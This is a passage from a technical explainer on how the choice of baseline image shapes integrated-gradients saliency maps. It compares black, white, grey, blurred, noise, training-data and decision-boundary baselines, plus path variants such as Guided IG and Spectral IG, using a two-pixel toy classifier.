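Exact calculation is impractical with many features because there are 2ᵈ sets, and Sarpong and Commey put the limit at about 20 features. Sampling random orders helps, but Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a single order for a 100 by 100 image takes 10,000 runs of the network. They also worry that the method uses images with target pixels scattered among baseline pixels, since the network was probably not trained on anything like them. The straight path has a milder version of this problem, because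 very dim photographs are also unusual.

### A baseline in one step

Integrated gradients also sheds light on older methods that never mention a baseline. Suppose we approximate it as crudely as possible, with a single step (m = 1) and a baseline of all zeros. The sum then has only one term, the slope at the target itself, and the formula reduces to

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − 0) × ∂F/∂xᵢ (x) = xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ (x)

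This is gradient times input. Cui and Fan use this derivation to identify the method's hidden baseline. The derivation also shows that the method assumes each slope stays constant between the baseline and the target. For the two-pixel target, the right pixel's slope is constant between black and the target, so gradient times input gives the correct (0, 1). The method failed on the saturated network because the slope changes between the baseline and the target.

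The hidden baseline is harder to identify when a method multiplies gradients by the activity of an inner layer instead of by the pixels. Cui and Fan discuss ODAM, which explains object detectors in this way. Its hidden baseline is an inner layer in which every value is zero, and they point out that we can't work back from this to a single image. A user of such a map would therefore be unable to see what the photograph was compared with.

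The plain gradient is different, since it doesn't multiply by any distance, and no baseline follows from it.

### Choosing a different path

The choice of baseline determines the total difference in score, but not how to divide it among the pixels. In the two-pixel classifier with the reversed baseline, a path through the all-black image assigns the whole difference to the right pixel, and a path through the all-white image assigns it to the left pixel. The path also matters when the score saturates. In the earlier network where either of two inputs is enough for the maximum score, the input we raise first gets the whole difference.

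Much of the work on paths has aimed to remove noise. Maps from integrated gradients often have scattered bright pixels in parts of the picture unrelated to the label. In *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues traced some of this noise to the straight path. In one of their examples, the score hardly changed over the last 70% of the path, yet the gradients there remained large. The contributions of irrelevant pixels should have cancelled out, but they accumulated because the gradients at different points were similar.

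Guided IG chooses the path as it goes. At each step it computes the gradient and moves only the 10% of unfinished pixels with the smallest slopes towards their target values, leaving pixels with steep slopes until later. To stop the path from straying too far from the straight line, a user can make it return to that line at fixed points called anchors.

They compared the maps with regions that people had marked, using a measure on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With the Inception network and ImageNet photographs, Guided IG raised the score from 0.655 to 0.712. An edge detector that ignored the classifier scored 0.610, not far behind even the improved map. On retinal photographs, Guided IG lowered the score from 0.833 to 0.619 without anchors but raised it to 0.863 with twenty, so the best path evidently depends on the kind of image.

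Guided IG keeps completeness because it still adds up gradients along a path, but the path now depends on the classifier, so linearity is no longer guaranteed. The attributions can also change sharply with the baseline. For the two-pixel classifier, the baselines (0.99, 0) and (1, 0.01) are almost identical and both score 0. From the first, the left pixel has the smaller slope and reaches its final value before the right pixel moves, so the right pixel gets all the credit. From the second, the order is reversed and the left pixel gets all the credit. Integrated gradients gives each pixel about half in both cases.

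*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, May 2026) keeps the black baseline but introduces the large shapes in a picture before the fine detail. For each colour, the difference between target and baseline is a grid of numbers. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique from linear algebra, splits this grid into a sum of simple patterns and gives each a strength. In photographs, the strongest patterns mostly carry the overall layout, and the weakest carry texture and noise.

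The path fades in stronger patterns first. At the recommended setting, the strongest pattern starts at the beginning of the path and is complete 40% of the way along. A pattern half as strong starts at 30% and is complete at 70%, and the weakest start at about 60%. Another setting fades in all the patterns together, which gives ordinary integrated gradients.

Kim and colleagues tested the maps by restoring pixels in order of importance, then removing them in the same order, and subtracting the second result from the first. On ImageNet with the ResNet18 network, Spectral IG scored 0.342, Blur IG 0.312, Guided IG 0.251 and integrated gradients 0.159. Blur IG is an older method whose path gradually sharpens a blurred photograph. Spectral IG scored best in seven of nine combinations of network and dataset, and took only about 16% longer than integrated gradients.

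These are solid gains, but the path can favour large shapes because it adds them first. When a score saturates early, the features added first tend to get the credit. The resulting explanation could be misleading for a classifier that relies on the texture of fur. The researchers note that their path is optimal only in how well it reconstructs the picture, which doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation.

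The path can also double back. Suppose the difference is a two-by-two grid with 0 in one corner and 1 in the others. The strongest pattern has a positive value in the corner that should be 0, so that pixel rises to about 0.4 before returning to 0. A pixel that is identical in both images can therefore get a nonzero attribution, and the theorem about paths that never double back doesn't cover the method.

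FRInGe, the method by Martino and Tschiatschek that alters the target until all classes are equally probable, lays out its path in the classifier's predictions instead of in the pixels. The procedure has three parts:

1. Find the shortest route from the target's prediction to the even one. If we take the square root of every probability, each prediction becomes a point on a sphere, and the shortest route is an arc. FRInGe marks a series of waypoints along it.
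2. Alter the image a little at a time so that its prediction follows the waypoints. Limits on each step keep the prediction and the pixels from changing too much, and a penalty discourages speckled changes.
3. Add up the gradients of the raw class score along the series of images, and reverse the sign so that the result runs from the final image to the target.

Without the penalty, the path could end at the kind of artificial baseline that Sundararajan and colleagues warned about. In the tests, versions without the smoothing did worse on most measures.

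Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other methods on six ImageNet networks. FRInGe came first on five of the six networks in a test of whether the size of the attributions matches the change in the classifier's confidence as pixels are restored. Blur IG did better in the ordinary tests that restore or remove pixels. On Inception-v3, for instance, Blur IG scored 0.758 for restoring pixels and FRInGe scored 0.709. The researchers suggest that Blur IG may have benefited because the test also used blurring.

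FRInGe doesn't always reach the even prediction. Its attributions add up to the difference in score between the target and the image where its path ends, so that image is the baseline. The user no longer picks the baseline directly, but the step limits and smoothing help determine it.

### The same axioms for every baseline

The axioms give no reason to prefer one baseline over another. They apply to any pair of images x and x', and all four rows of the table for the two-pixel classifier satisfy them. The theorems select a path between two images that we have already chosen. Scale invariance doesn't narrow the choice of baseline either, because a change of units converts the baseline along with the target. Lundstrom and colleagues extended the axioms to methods that average over many baselines. The attributions then add up to F(x) minus the average baseline score, but this holds for any collection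 of baselines.

The advice to use a baseline image with no signal and a score near zero is therefore independent of the axioms. Cui and Fan, for example, build on integrated gradients but reject the condition on the score and allow any image as the baseline.

A better path can't make up for an unsuitable baseline. When the baseline is black, the straight path, Guided IG and every order in the Shapley calculation leave the left pixel of the two-pixel classifier unchanged, so they give it zero credit. These methods can give it credit only if that pixel is brighter in the baseline.

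## What it means for a baseline image to be neutral

The usual advice is to choose a neutral baseline, but researchers mean at least five different things by this:

- The classifier gives the baseline a score near zero for the class in question.
- A person who looks at the baseline sees no signal in it.
- The classifier has no preference between the classes.
- The baseline shows nothing of what caused the target's classification.
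- The baseline is a natural zero point for images, whatever the classifier outputs for it.

People often use several of these senses at once. Sundararajan and colleagues describe the black image as one for which an object classifier's prediction is neutral, but they also ask for a near-zero score and a complete absence of signal. In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) call the requirement that a baseline be uninformative "fuzzy" and list six ways to meet it. The differences matter because an image can be neutral in one sense but not in another.

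### A score near zero

This meaning is the easiest to check, since we only have to run the baseline through the classifier. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark for attribution methods on molecules, uses "neutral" in roughly this sense. It takes an all-zeros input as its baseline and justifies the choice by pointing out that all its networks predict "no pattern present" for this input.

However, a low score is a weak requirement, because most classes score low on any image. Probabilities add up to 1, so a classifier with 1,000 classes can give at most nine of them a score above 0.1.

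Sundararajan and colleagues warn about one example, a picture of a microscope altered very slightly so that it scores zero for "elephant". If we used it as the baseline to explain a photograph of an elephant, the outline of the microscope could appear in the saliency map. An unaltered photograph of a microscope would probably score near zero too, so it could cause the same problem.

It would be worse to start from the elephant photograph itself. If a tiny change brought its "elephant" score down to zero, the altered photograph would pass the test while still showing the whole elephant. The attributions would add up correctly, but they would divide the score among the only differences between the two photographs, which nobody can see.

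Nor can a low score single out one baseline, since the black, white and reversed images all score 0 in the two-pixel classifier.

### An image with no visible signal

A blank image avoids the microscope problem because it has no shapes. But a network can still respond to an image that looks empty to a person, as DETR does when it outputs boxes for a black image.

A blank baseline is also supposed to represent missing features, but an image classifier needs a value for every pixel. In the games for which Shapley designed his method, a player can be absent, whereas we can only imitate a missing pixel by giving it some value. Researchers call this imitated absence missingness. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the value must be one that real inputs can have, so we can't tell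 a placeholder for a missing feature from a real feature with the same value.

With a black baseline, for example, a pixel in a black cat's fur gets no credit, just like the dark left pixel of the two-pixel target. Sarpong and Commey likewise write that black pixels are themselves features. With a white baseline, the black cat's fur could get credit, but a white cat's fur would get none. According to Ancona and colleagues, no one can remove a feature outright from current networks without retraining them.

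*Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, a 2023 conference paper, notes that no theory existed for checking whether a baseline value removes all the signal from an input. It proposes splitting the network's score into the patterns the network has learned and using those patterns to judge the baseline.

Ancona and colleagues give a different reason for using zeros. Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a function such as ReLU. If every bias is zero, an input of all zeros produces zeros in every layer, including the raw class scores, because ReLU(0) = 0. They report that real networks, which do have biases, often output values near zero for this input too. They call the choice of zero reasonable but arbitrary.

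This is an argument for an input of zeros, which isn't always a black image. Ancona and colleagues rescaled their images so that brightness ran from −1 to 1, which makes black −1 and an input of all zeros mid-grey.

### An image on the decision boundary

On another view, a baseline is neutral if the classifier's output for it favors neither decision. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (Izzo, Lipani and colleagues, 2020) bases this on how people use a model. Suppose a bank refuses a loan whenever the predicted risk of default is above 20%. The baseline should then be an input that scores exactly 0.2, which the paper calls the neutrality value. The attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and this threshold, which is probably what a rejected applicant wants explained.

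Many inputs can have the same score. In the two-pixel classifier with a threshold of 0.5, every image on the curve right × (1 − left) = 0.5 qualifies, from (0, 0.5) to (0.5, 1). To narrow the choice, Izzo and colleagues define fair baselines, which treat all features alike. The definition applies to models in which raising a given feature always pushes the score the same way. For some fraction p between 0 and 1, feature j of the baseline is

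x'ⱼ = Cⱼ⁻¹(p) if the feature raises the score, and Cⱼ⁻¹(1 − p) if it lowers it

where Cⱼ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a fraction p of the data lies. At p = 0 every feature has its least favourable value, and at p = 1 its most favourable. The score changes continuously in between, so it must equal the neutrality value at some p.

If each pixel's brightness is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the fair baselines for the two-pixel classifier are the images (1 − p, p). The classifier gives these images a score of p², which equals 0.5 when p is about 0.71, so the neutral baseline is about (0.29, 0.71).

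The proof covers networks with a single layer. For deeper networks, Izzo and colleagues treat each neuron as a small single-layer network and work backwards from the output. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers, which rules the method out for most image classifiers.

They tested the idea on 100 synthetic datasets with five features each, and on records of credit card clients with 23 features. When they replaced features with baseline values, only the neutral baseline brought the model steadily down to complete uncertainty in every case. This end point was expected because they had chosen the baseline to score 0.5. In a second test, they removed the features that each method ranked highest and retrained the model. Baselines drawn from the data did best on the synthetic datasets, while the neutral baseline did best on the credit card records.

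### Searching the boundary

Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, treat lying on the decision boundary as part of what "neutral" means. They add two conditions: the baseline should resemble the training data, and it should be as close as possible to the target. Their search, for a classifier with two classes, works like this:

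1. Start from an image and compute its score.
2. Pick a random training example from the class that the classifier does not currently favour.
3. Move the image towards that example. The fraction of the distance to cover is the gap between the score and 0.5, so the steps get smaller near the boundary.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the score is 0.5, within a chosen margin.

Repeating the search produces a collection of boundary images, from which the user picks the one closest to the target.

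Suppose the target (0, 1) and the reversed image (1, 0) are the only examples of their classes in the two-pixel classifier. The search starts at the target, which scores 1. This is 0.5 too high, so the first step goes halfway to the reversed image, to (0.5, 0.5). That image scores 0.25, so the next step goes a quarter of the way back towards the target, to (0.375, 0.625), which scores 0.39. The next two scores are 0.44 and 0.47, and the image approaches (0.29, 0.71).

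If the black image replaced the reversed one, the search would reach the boundary at (0, 0.5) in a single step. That point is 0.5 away from the target, while (0.29, 0.71) is 0.41 away, so Morasso and colleagues would choose (0.29, 0.71). Izzo and colleagues' definition happens to give the same baseline here. The two usually differ, because a fair baseline stays the same even when a new target has a different closest boundary point.

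A continuous score guarantees that the line between examples of the two classes crosses the boundary. Morasso and colleagues also offer a proof that the search ends, but it only shows that the search can't stop anywhere except at the boundary. To prevent endless loops, they let the user shrink the steps during the search, but if the steps shrink too quickly, the search could stall before it reaches the boundary.

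They prefer the closest point for two reasons. First, a straight path from a distant boundary point may cross the boundary again on its way to the target, which mixes gradients from unrelated parts of the boundary. This can't happen from the closest point, because any second crossing would be even closer to the target. Second, at the closest point, the target lies in the direction in which the score rises fastest. Each pixel's change therefore raises the score and the attributions are positive, although this is only guaranteed at the start of the path, since the gradient can turn later.

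Morasso and colleagues count positive attributions as an advantage because the user doesn't have to interpret signs. But the attributions are positive largely because of the choice of baseline, so their being positive is not evidence that the explanation is right. A map that is always positive also can't show evidence against the class.

All the experiments use synthetic data, consisting of three datasets with two or three features and 2,500 simulated brain images in which 53 of 5,290 pixels carried information. With two features, the search found the same boundary as SplineCAM, a method that computes it exactly. For the brain images, the researchers could check the result only on a two-dimensional projection. Integrated gradients gave only positive attributions with the chosen baseline, but both positive and negative ones with a random baseline. The researchers name the synthetic data and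 the use of a single attribution method as their main limitations.

Finding a neutral baseline may be much harder for photographs. Sagemüller and Verdier describe the boundary of an image classifier as crinkled, with thin folds that reach very close to the target. The closest boundary point could then be an adversarial image that looks exactly like the target. Requiring the baseline to resemble the training data might not help, because the adversarial image also looks like an ordinary photograph.

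### No preference among many classes

With two classes, having no preference means a score of 0.5 for each. With 1,000 classes, it could mean that the image lies on the boundary between two classes, scoring 0.5 for "bee", 0.5 for "fly" and 0 for the other 998. It could also mean that every class scores 0.001.

Entropy measures how even a prediction is. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

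The tie between "bee" and "fly" has an entropy of 1 bit, and the completely even prediction has about 10 bits, the maximum for 1,000 classes. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) proposes using the image whose prediction has the highest entropy as the baseline. It sorts earlier baselines by whether they are uninformative for people, for the data or for the model, and finds hardly any that are uninformative for the model. Its experiments used baselines with one uniform value to keep the computation manageable.

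In the two-pixel classifier, a uniform image of brightness g scores g × (1 − g). Mid-grey has the highest score of these images, 0.25, so it comes closest to an even split between "step" and "no step", although the odds are still three to one for "no step".

Schrouff and colleagues apply the same idea inside the network. Let a be the activity in the layer before the output of a two-class classifier, and let the score be σ(w·a + b), where w holds the weights, b is the bias and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. The maximum-entropy baseline closest to a is

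a' = a − (w·a + b) w / ‖w‖²

Putting a' into the score gives w·a' + b = 0, and so a probability of 0.5. With two classes, the closest boundary point therefore also gives the most even prediction. However, a' is a list of activities, and there may be no image that produces it. A related baseline, from Picard and colleagues, is an image built to give the last layer zero input.

### Ignoring the classifier's output

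Cui and Fan think it is a mistake to involve the score at all. Their main example is DETR, which outputs the coordinates of a box as well as a class score. Zero is the natural starting point for the pixels, coordinates and class score, but an image whose pixels are all zero will hardly ever produce zero for both outputs. They argue that it is almost impossible in a deep network to work backwards from the desired outputs to an image that produces them, so they choose the image and accept whatever outputs follow.

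They also explain why the score condition seemed to work for image classifiers. These end with softmax, the function that converts raw scores s₁, s₂ and so on into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Softmax exaggerates differences between raw scores. With two classes, raw scores of 5 and 0 become probabilities of 0.993 and 0.007. Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores. If 1,000 classes all have a raw score of 5, each gets a probability of 0.001, the same as if every raw score were 0. A near-zero probability is therefore easy to achieve, and we can infer little from it about the raw scores. Box coordinates don't pass through softmax, and the condition fails for them.

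This argument is convincing for box coordinates, because a left edge at zero only means that the box begins at the left side of the image, not that anything is absent. It is weaker for class scores, because a probability of zero has a clear meaning and leaves the target's whole score to be explained.

They let the user choose any image as the baseline, so requiring it to be "neutral" no longer rules anything out. They prefer black because zero is the starting point for pixels, but zero is mid-grey in a network like those of Ancona and colleagues, so that reasoning doesn't lead to a black image there.

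### Which meanings are compatible

The remaining meaning is Sagemüller and Verdier's minimum requirement, that the baseline show none of the features that cause the target's classification. This meaning is the most important for the saliency problem, but also the hardest to check. In their illustration, the baseline for a photograph of a bee is a blurred copy, which may well keep some of the bee's colours.

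The table applies the first four meanings to the two-pixel classifier. It omits Cui and Fan's, which would allow all five images.

| Baseline (left, right) | F | Score near zero? | Looks blank? | No preference? | Free of the cause? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0), all black | 0 | Yes | Yes | No | No, the left pixel is dark |
| (1, 1), all white | 0 | Yes | Yes | No | No, the right pixel is bright |
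| (1, 0), reversed | 0 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| (0.5, 0.5), all grey | 0.25 | No | Yes | No | No, both pixels are halfway |
| (0.29, 0.71), on the boundary | 0.5 | No | No | Yes | No, it is a weaker step |

No image passes more than two tests. An image can have a low score and look blank, or have a low score and be free of the cause, but here no image can be both blank and free of the cause. In a uniform image of brightness g, the right pixel is bright to the degree g and the left pixel is dark to the degree 1 − g. These add up to 1, so at least one part of the cause is always present. With real photographs, the conflict arises whenever the colour of the blank image is part of what the classifier responds to. If the classifier recognises a bee by its yellow stripes alone, however, a black image could be both blank and free of the cause.

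With two classes, a baseline cannot both give the target class a low score and favor neither class, because an image that favors neither scores 0.5 for each. Using such an image as the baseline leaves at most half of the target's score to explain. With 1,000 classes, a baseline can meet both conditions if favoring no class means an even prediction, since each class then scores 0.001.

Whether an image on the boundary can be free of the cause depends on the classes. A classifier that must choose between "bee" and "fly" might reasonably give 0.5 to an image that contains neither. But if the choice is between a pattern and no pattern, as in *WOMBAT* or the two-pixel classifier, an image with no trace of the pattern should score near zero. An image that scores 0.5 therefore probably contains some of the pattern, and (0.29, 0.71) does contain a fainter version of the target's step.

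## Common baseline images and what each one hides

Most people who make a saliency map use a ready-made baseline rather than search for an image on the decision boundary. The usual choices are a black, white or grey rectangle, random noise, an altered copy of the target, or photographs from the training data. Sturmfels and colleagues described most of these in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, when little research had examined how the choice affects integrated gradients. They changed only the baseline, using Inception V4 throughout, a network that correctly labels over 80% of ImageNet's validation photographs. They argue that each baseline depends on an assumption about what it means for a pixel to be missing.

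The two-pixel classifier, F = right × (1 − left), gives a first idea of how much the attributions depend on the choice of baseline. The table compares the earlier integrated gradients results for the target (0, 1) with those for a blurred-copy baseline and for an average of two baselines.

| Baseline | Image (left, right) | Left pixel | Right pixel | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
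| White | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Grey, also the blurred copy | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Most distant image (reversed) | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average over black and white | (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The black and white baselines each match one of the two pixels, so the other pixel gets all the credit. The grey row's total falls short of 1 by the grey image's own score. Fully blurring a two-pixel image replaces both pixels with their average, which produces the same grey image. The most distant image is the reversed one. Both pixels differ from it, and they share the credit. The last row has the same numbers, but it averages two comparisons that each give all the credit to a different pixel, and the average hides this.

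### Black, white and grey

A black baseline image has the value 0 in every pixel, so it represents absence as a lack of light. Black pixels in the target, such as the black cat's fur, then get no credit. Nearly black pixels get little credit, because integrated gradients multiplies the average slope for a pixel at 5% brightness by only 0.05.

One of the maps by Sturmfels and colleagues is missing the black parts of a killer whale. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem for gradient times input, where the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the classifier correctly recognises the ball.

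If black really means that nothing is there, it is reasonable to give black pixels no credit, and Sturmfels and colleagues accept that this is part of the definition of a baseline. This defence works best for data such as MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in white on black, but black can carry information even there. The gap at the top of a 4 helps to distinguish it from a 9, and a black baseline gives the gap no credit. The problem can be more serious outside images. Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. For a patient with a blood sugar of 0, which would be fatal, a baseline of zeros gives blood sugar no importance.

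A white baseline uses white to represent missing features, so the saliency map hides white things such as snow and paper. A baseline of any other single colour hides features of that colour in the same way. "Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines" (2020) lets readers pick a baseline colour from a photograph. Pixels of that colour then appear dark on the map, even if they belong to the main object.

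A grey baseline is either mid-grey or the average colour of the training images, which for ImageNet is also a grey. Absence here means ordinary brightness. Dark and bright pixels can both get credit, but a grey elephant on a grey road would be hard to see on the saliency map. A plain grey image is also unlike any ordinary photograph, and Sarpong and Commey point out that an average image can be highly untypical of the images that went into it.

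Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* that a black image is a statistical outlier for most trained networks, so an explanation relative to it can seem irrelevant. They suspect there may be no fixed baseline that suits every target and also stays close to the data.

### When zero is not black

A baseline of zeros is black only if the network's inputs represent black as 0. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017), Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues tested how much this matters by building two networks that give identical outputs for every digit. The first reads MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The second reads the same digits with 1 subtracted from every value, so black is −1 and white is 0.

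A neuron in the first layer, with weights w and bias b, computes w·x + b. Adding a constant m to every image changes this result by w·m, and a new bias of b − w·m cancels the change:

w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

The networks are identical after that point, so they have the same scores and gradients for corresponding images, and their maps should be the same too. But integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros gave different maps, because zero is black in one network's data and white in the other's. In the two-pixel classifier, this shift would change the attributions from (0, 1) to (1, 0). The maps agreed when the researchers set the baseline to the lowest pixel value in each network's data, which is black for both.

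They then made the black baseline fail as well. They added a chequerboard pattern to every image, instead of a single number, and again adjusted the biases to cancel it. A uniform baseline doesn't contain the chequerboard, so the pattern appeared in the saliency maps although it had no effect on the network's output. They did the same with a hand-drawn cat, faint enough to leave the digit readable, and the cat was visible in the explanation for the digit. Only PatternAttribution, which works out its reference from how pixel values vary together in the data, gave the same map for both networks every time.

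Kindermans and colleagues conclude that attribution methods should satisfy "input invariance", meaning that a map should change under a transformation of the images only if the network is sensitive to that transformation. We can fix integrated gradients by adding m to the baseline as well as to the target, which leaves x − x' and every attribution unchanged. The fault therefore lies in specifying the baseline as a number, such as 0, instead of as the picture we mean. But this fix requires knowing about the shift, and someone who receives only the second network has no reason to guess that its inputs represent black as a chequerboard.

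### The most distant image and the blurred copy

The maximum distance baseline avoids having a blind spot for any colour. It sets each colour value to 0 or 1, whichever is further from its value in the target image, so 0.3 becomes 1 and 0.8 becomes 0. Every value then changes by at least half the scale.

Sturmfels and colleagues object that this image contains a lot of information about the original, so it no longer represents missing features. A photograph of a dark bee on a bright flower would become a negative in which the bee's outline is still visible. In the two-pixel classifier, reversing the pixels happens to remove the whole cause. But a network that recognises bees by their outline might still recognise a bee in the negative, and comparing the two images would then fail to credit the outline.

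A blurred copy replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, so it represents missing information as lost detail. Sturmfels and colleagues took this idea from Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi, who had used blur to delete parts of a picture. Blur probably matches what people mean by missing visual information better than a black rectangle does, and unlike the rectangle, it depends on the photograph.

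A blurred baseline hides pixels that look like their neighbours. Inside an evenly coloured area, the average of the surroundings is nearly the same as the pixel, so xᵢ − x'ᵢ is close to 0, while at an edge it is large. The map therefore emphasises edges and fine texture. If a network recognised a polar bear by its large white area, the map would show mostly the bear's outline. A narrow blur leaves the object recognisable, while a wide one removes shapes but can keep the overall colours.

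### Averaging over many baselines

A uniform noise image has a random value from the valid range in every pixel. It represents absence as a lack of any pattern, which has some appeal because nobody has to choose a colour. But a pixel gets almost no credit if its random value happens to fall close to the target's value. If the noise image for the two-pixel classifier is (0.1, 0.2), the left pixel gets 0.06 and the right one 0.76. For (0.8, 0.9) it is the other way round. A single noise image therefore has randomly scattered blind spots, which leave artefacts on the map.

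One remedy is to average the attributions over many noise images. For the two-pixel classifier, the average over all possible noise images is (0.375, 0.375).

*XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019), which looks for important regions rather than single pixels, uses two baselines, one black and one white. With black alone, integrated gradients left out the centre of a black beetle in a photograph and highlighted the bright background. A pixel of brightness x is at a distance x from black and 1 − x from white. These distances always add up to 1, so, according to the paper, every pixel has an equal chance of contributing. The paper avoids random baselines because their maps change from run to run and can contain accidental patterns.

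XRAI itself works as follows:

1. Divide the photograph into segments of similar colour, using six settings that give coarser or finer divisions.
2. Compute integrated gradients with the black and the white baseline.
3. Start with an empty selection and repeatedly add the segment with the highest total attribution for its area.

The researchers tested the maps by starting with a blurred photograph, sharpening the highest-ranked parts first, and measuring how quickly the class probability recovered as information returned. Higher scores are better. With the Inception network, integrated gradients scored 0.530 with a black baseline, 0.601 with black and white, and 0.595 with four random baselines. With ResNet50, the scores were 0.515, 0.575 and 0.623. Adding white improved the score on both networks, and using black and white took half as many runs as using four random baselines. Grouping pixels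 into regions, as XRAI does, helped more, with scores of 0.720 on Inception and 0.749 on ResNet50.

However, the argument about equal chances is weaker than it looks because it leaves out the signs of the differences. A pixel with value x differs from black by x and from white by x − 1, which is negative. We need the general formula for averaging over baselines to see the effect.

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, call this average expected gradients. Let D be any collection of baselines, or a rule for drawing them at random. The method averages the integrated gradients attribution of each pixel over D:

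EGᵢ = E[ IGᵢ(x, x') ], with x' drawn from D

Here E stands for the average. Integrated gradients is itself an average, over the fraction α of the path that we have covered. We can therefore merge the two and draw a baseline and a point on the path at the same time:

EGᵢ = E[ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ (x' + α(x − x')) ], with x' drawn from D and α drawn evenly between 0 and 1

The merging greatly reduces computation. With 100 baselines and 200 steps for each, the direct method computes 20,000 gradients. Expected gradients computes one gradient per draw, and Sturmfels and colleagues used 500 draws for their maps.

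Now take the simplest classifier, a weighted sum of the pixels, whose gradient for pixel i is always the weight wᵢ. The formula becomes

EGᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of x'ᵢ)

Averaging over many baselines is then the same as using one baseline, their average image. The average of black and white is mid-grey, and so is the average of all uniform noise images. A mid-grey pixel would get no credit in either case, because its attributions relative to black and white would cancel exactly. In a deep network the slopes differ from path to path, so the cancellation is normally incomplete. For instance, the two-pixel target gets (0.5, 0.5) from black and white together but (0.375, 0.375) from grey. Averaging over baselines may well weaken a blind spot, but it isn't guaranteed to remove it.

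### Photographs from the training data

Erion and colleagues use the training photographs themselves as D. They treat a missing pixel as unknown, rather than black or blurred, so it could have any value that appears at that place in the data. This avoids having to invent a colour or a type of noise, and the baselines are images that the network can handle. However, the images between baseline and target can look unlike anything in the training set, such as a blend of one third goldfinch and two thirds truck.

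Erion and colleagues developed expected gradients so that they could compute attributions during training and penalise a network for maps they considered implausible, such as speckled ones. Integrated gradients would have made every training step very slow. Expected gradients needed only one draw per image, because the errors average out over many steps. A full pass through the data uses every training image as a baseline.

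On synthetic data with correlated features, expected gradients beat integrated gradients on 17 of 18 measures of whether an attribution method finds the important features. Most of the margins were small, for example 3.731 against 3.667 on one measure, and the data were not images.

Strictly, the attributions add up to F(x) minus the average score of the baselines, although Erion and colleagues describe completeness as the attributions adding up to the network's output. The average is usually tiny with 1,000 classes, because few photographs in the sample show the target's class, but it can be large with two. Suppose the training data for the two-pixel classifier consist half of the image (0, 1) and half of (1, 0). Half the comparisons are then with an image identical to the target and give (0, 0), and the other half give (0.5, 0.5). The average attributions are (0.25, 0.25), which add up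 to only half of the target's score.

Features that are common in the training data also get too little attribution. If most photographs have blue sky at the top, a blue pixel there will differ little from most of the baselines. Positive and negative attributions can cancel, as they did in Merrick and Taly's study of bicycle rentals. The average also converges more slowly. Sturmfels and colleagues found that, with the same number of samples, the attributions summed to a total further from the correct one than with a single baseline. They call it subjective whether avoiding colour-blindness justifies the slower convergence.

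### Gaussian noise and SmoothGrad

A Gaussian noise baseline is the target image with random changes to its pixel values. Small changes are more likely than large ones, and the standard deviation σ sets their typical size. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes noise around the target as a common choice for averaging. It is an odd way to represent absence, though, because with a small σ the baseline still shows the whole object and gets nearly the same score as the target, leaving little difference to explain. If σ is very large and we keep the values within the valid range, the result approaches uniform noise.

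The formula for the weighted-sum classifier gives every pixel an attribution of 0 if pixel values have no range limits, because the noisy copies then average to the target itself.

Gaussian baselines matter mainly because of their connection with SmoothGrad, a popular way of cleaning up gradient maps. Smilkov and colleagues noticed that the gradient can change sharply between two images that look identical to a person. They therefore averaged it over n noisy copies of the target:

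SmoothGradᵢ = (1/n) × Σⱼ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x + εⱼ), for j = 1 to n

where each εⱼ is a fresh image of Gaussian noise. Noise of 10% to 20% of the brightness range usually worked well, and more than 50 copies made little visible difference. Smilkov and colleagues judged this by eye, since they had no correct maps to compare with. Sarpong and Commey point out that the average is exactly the gradient of a smoothed classifier, whose score for an image is the average of F over noisy copies of that image. So SmoothGrad gives a correct gradient, but for a slightly different classifier.

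In this form SmoothGrad has no baseline. To connect it with expected gradients, write the Gaussian baseline as x' = x + ε. Then x − x' = −ε, and the image at a fraction α of the path is

x' + α(x − x') = x + ε − αε = x + (1 − α)ε

Putting both into the formula for expected gradients gives

EGᵢ = E[ −εᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ (x + (1 − α)ε) ]

(Sturmfels and colleagues leave out the minus sign, which makes no difference to a map of absolute values.) Some people multiply SmoothGrad by the input, and that version is

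E[ (xᵢ + εᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ (x + ε) ]

SmoothGrad takes the gradient at the noisy image, whereas expected gradients takes it anywhere between the noisy image and the target. Expected gradients then multiplies the gradient only by the noise, but SmoothGrad multiplies it by the whole noisy image, which brings back the zero baseline hidden in gradient times input.

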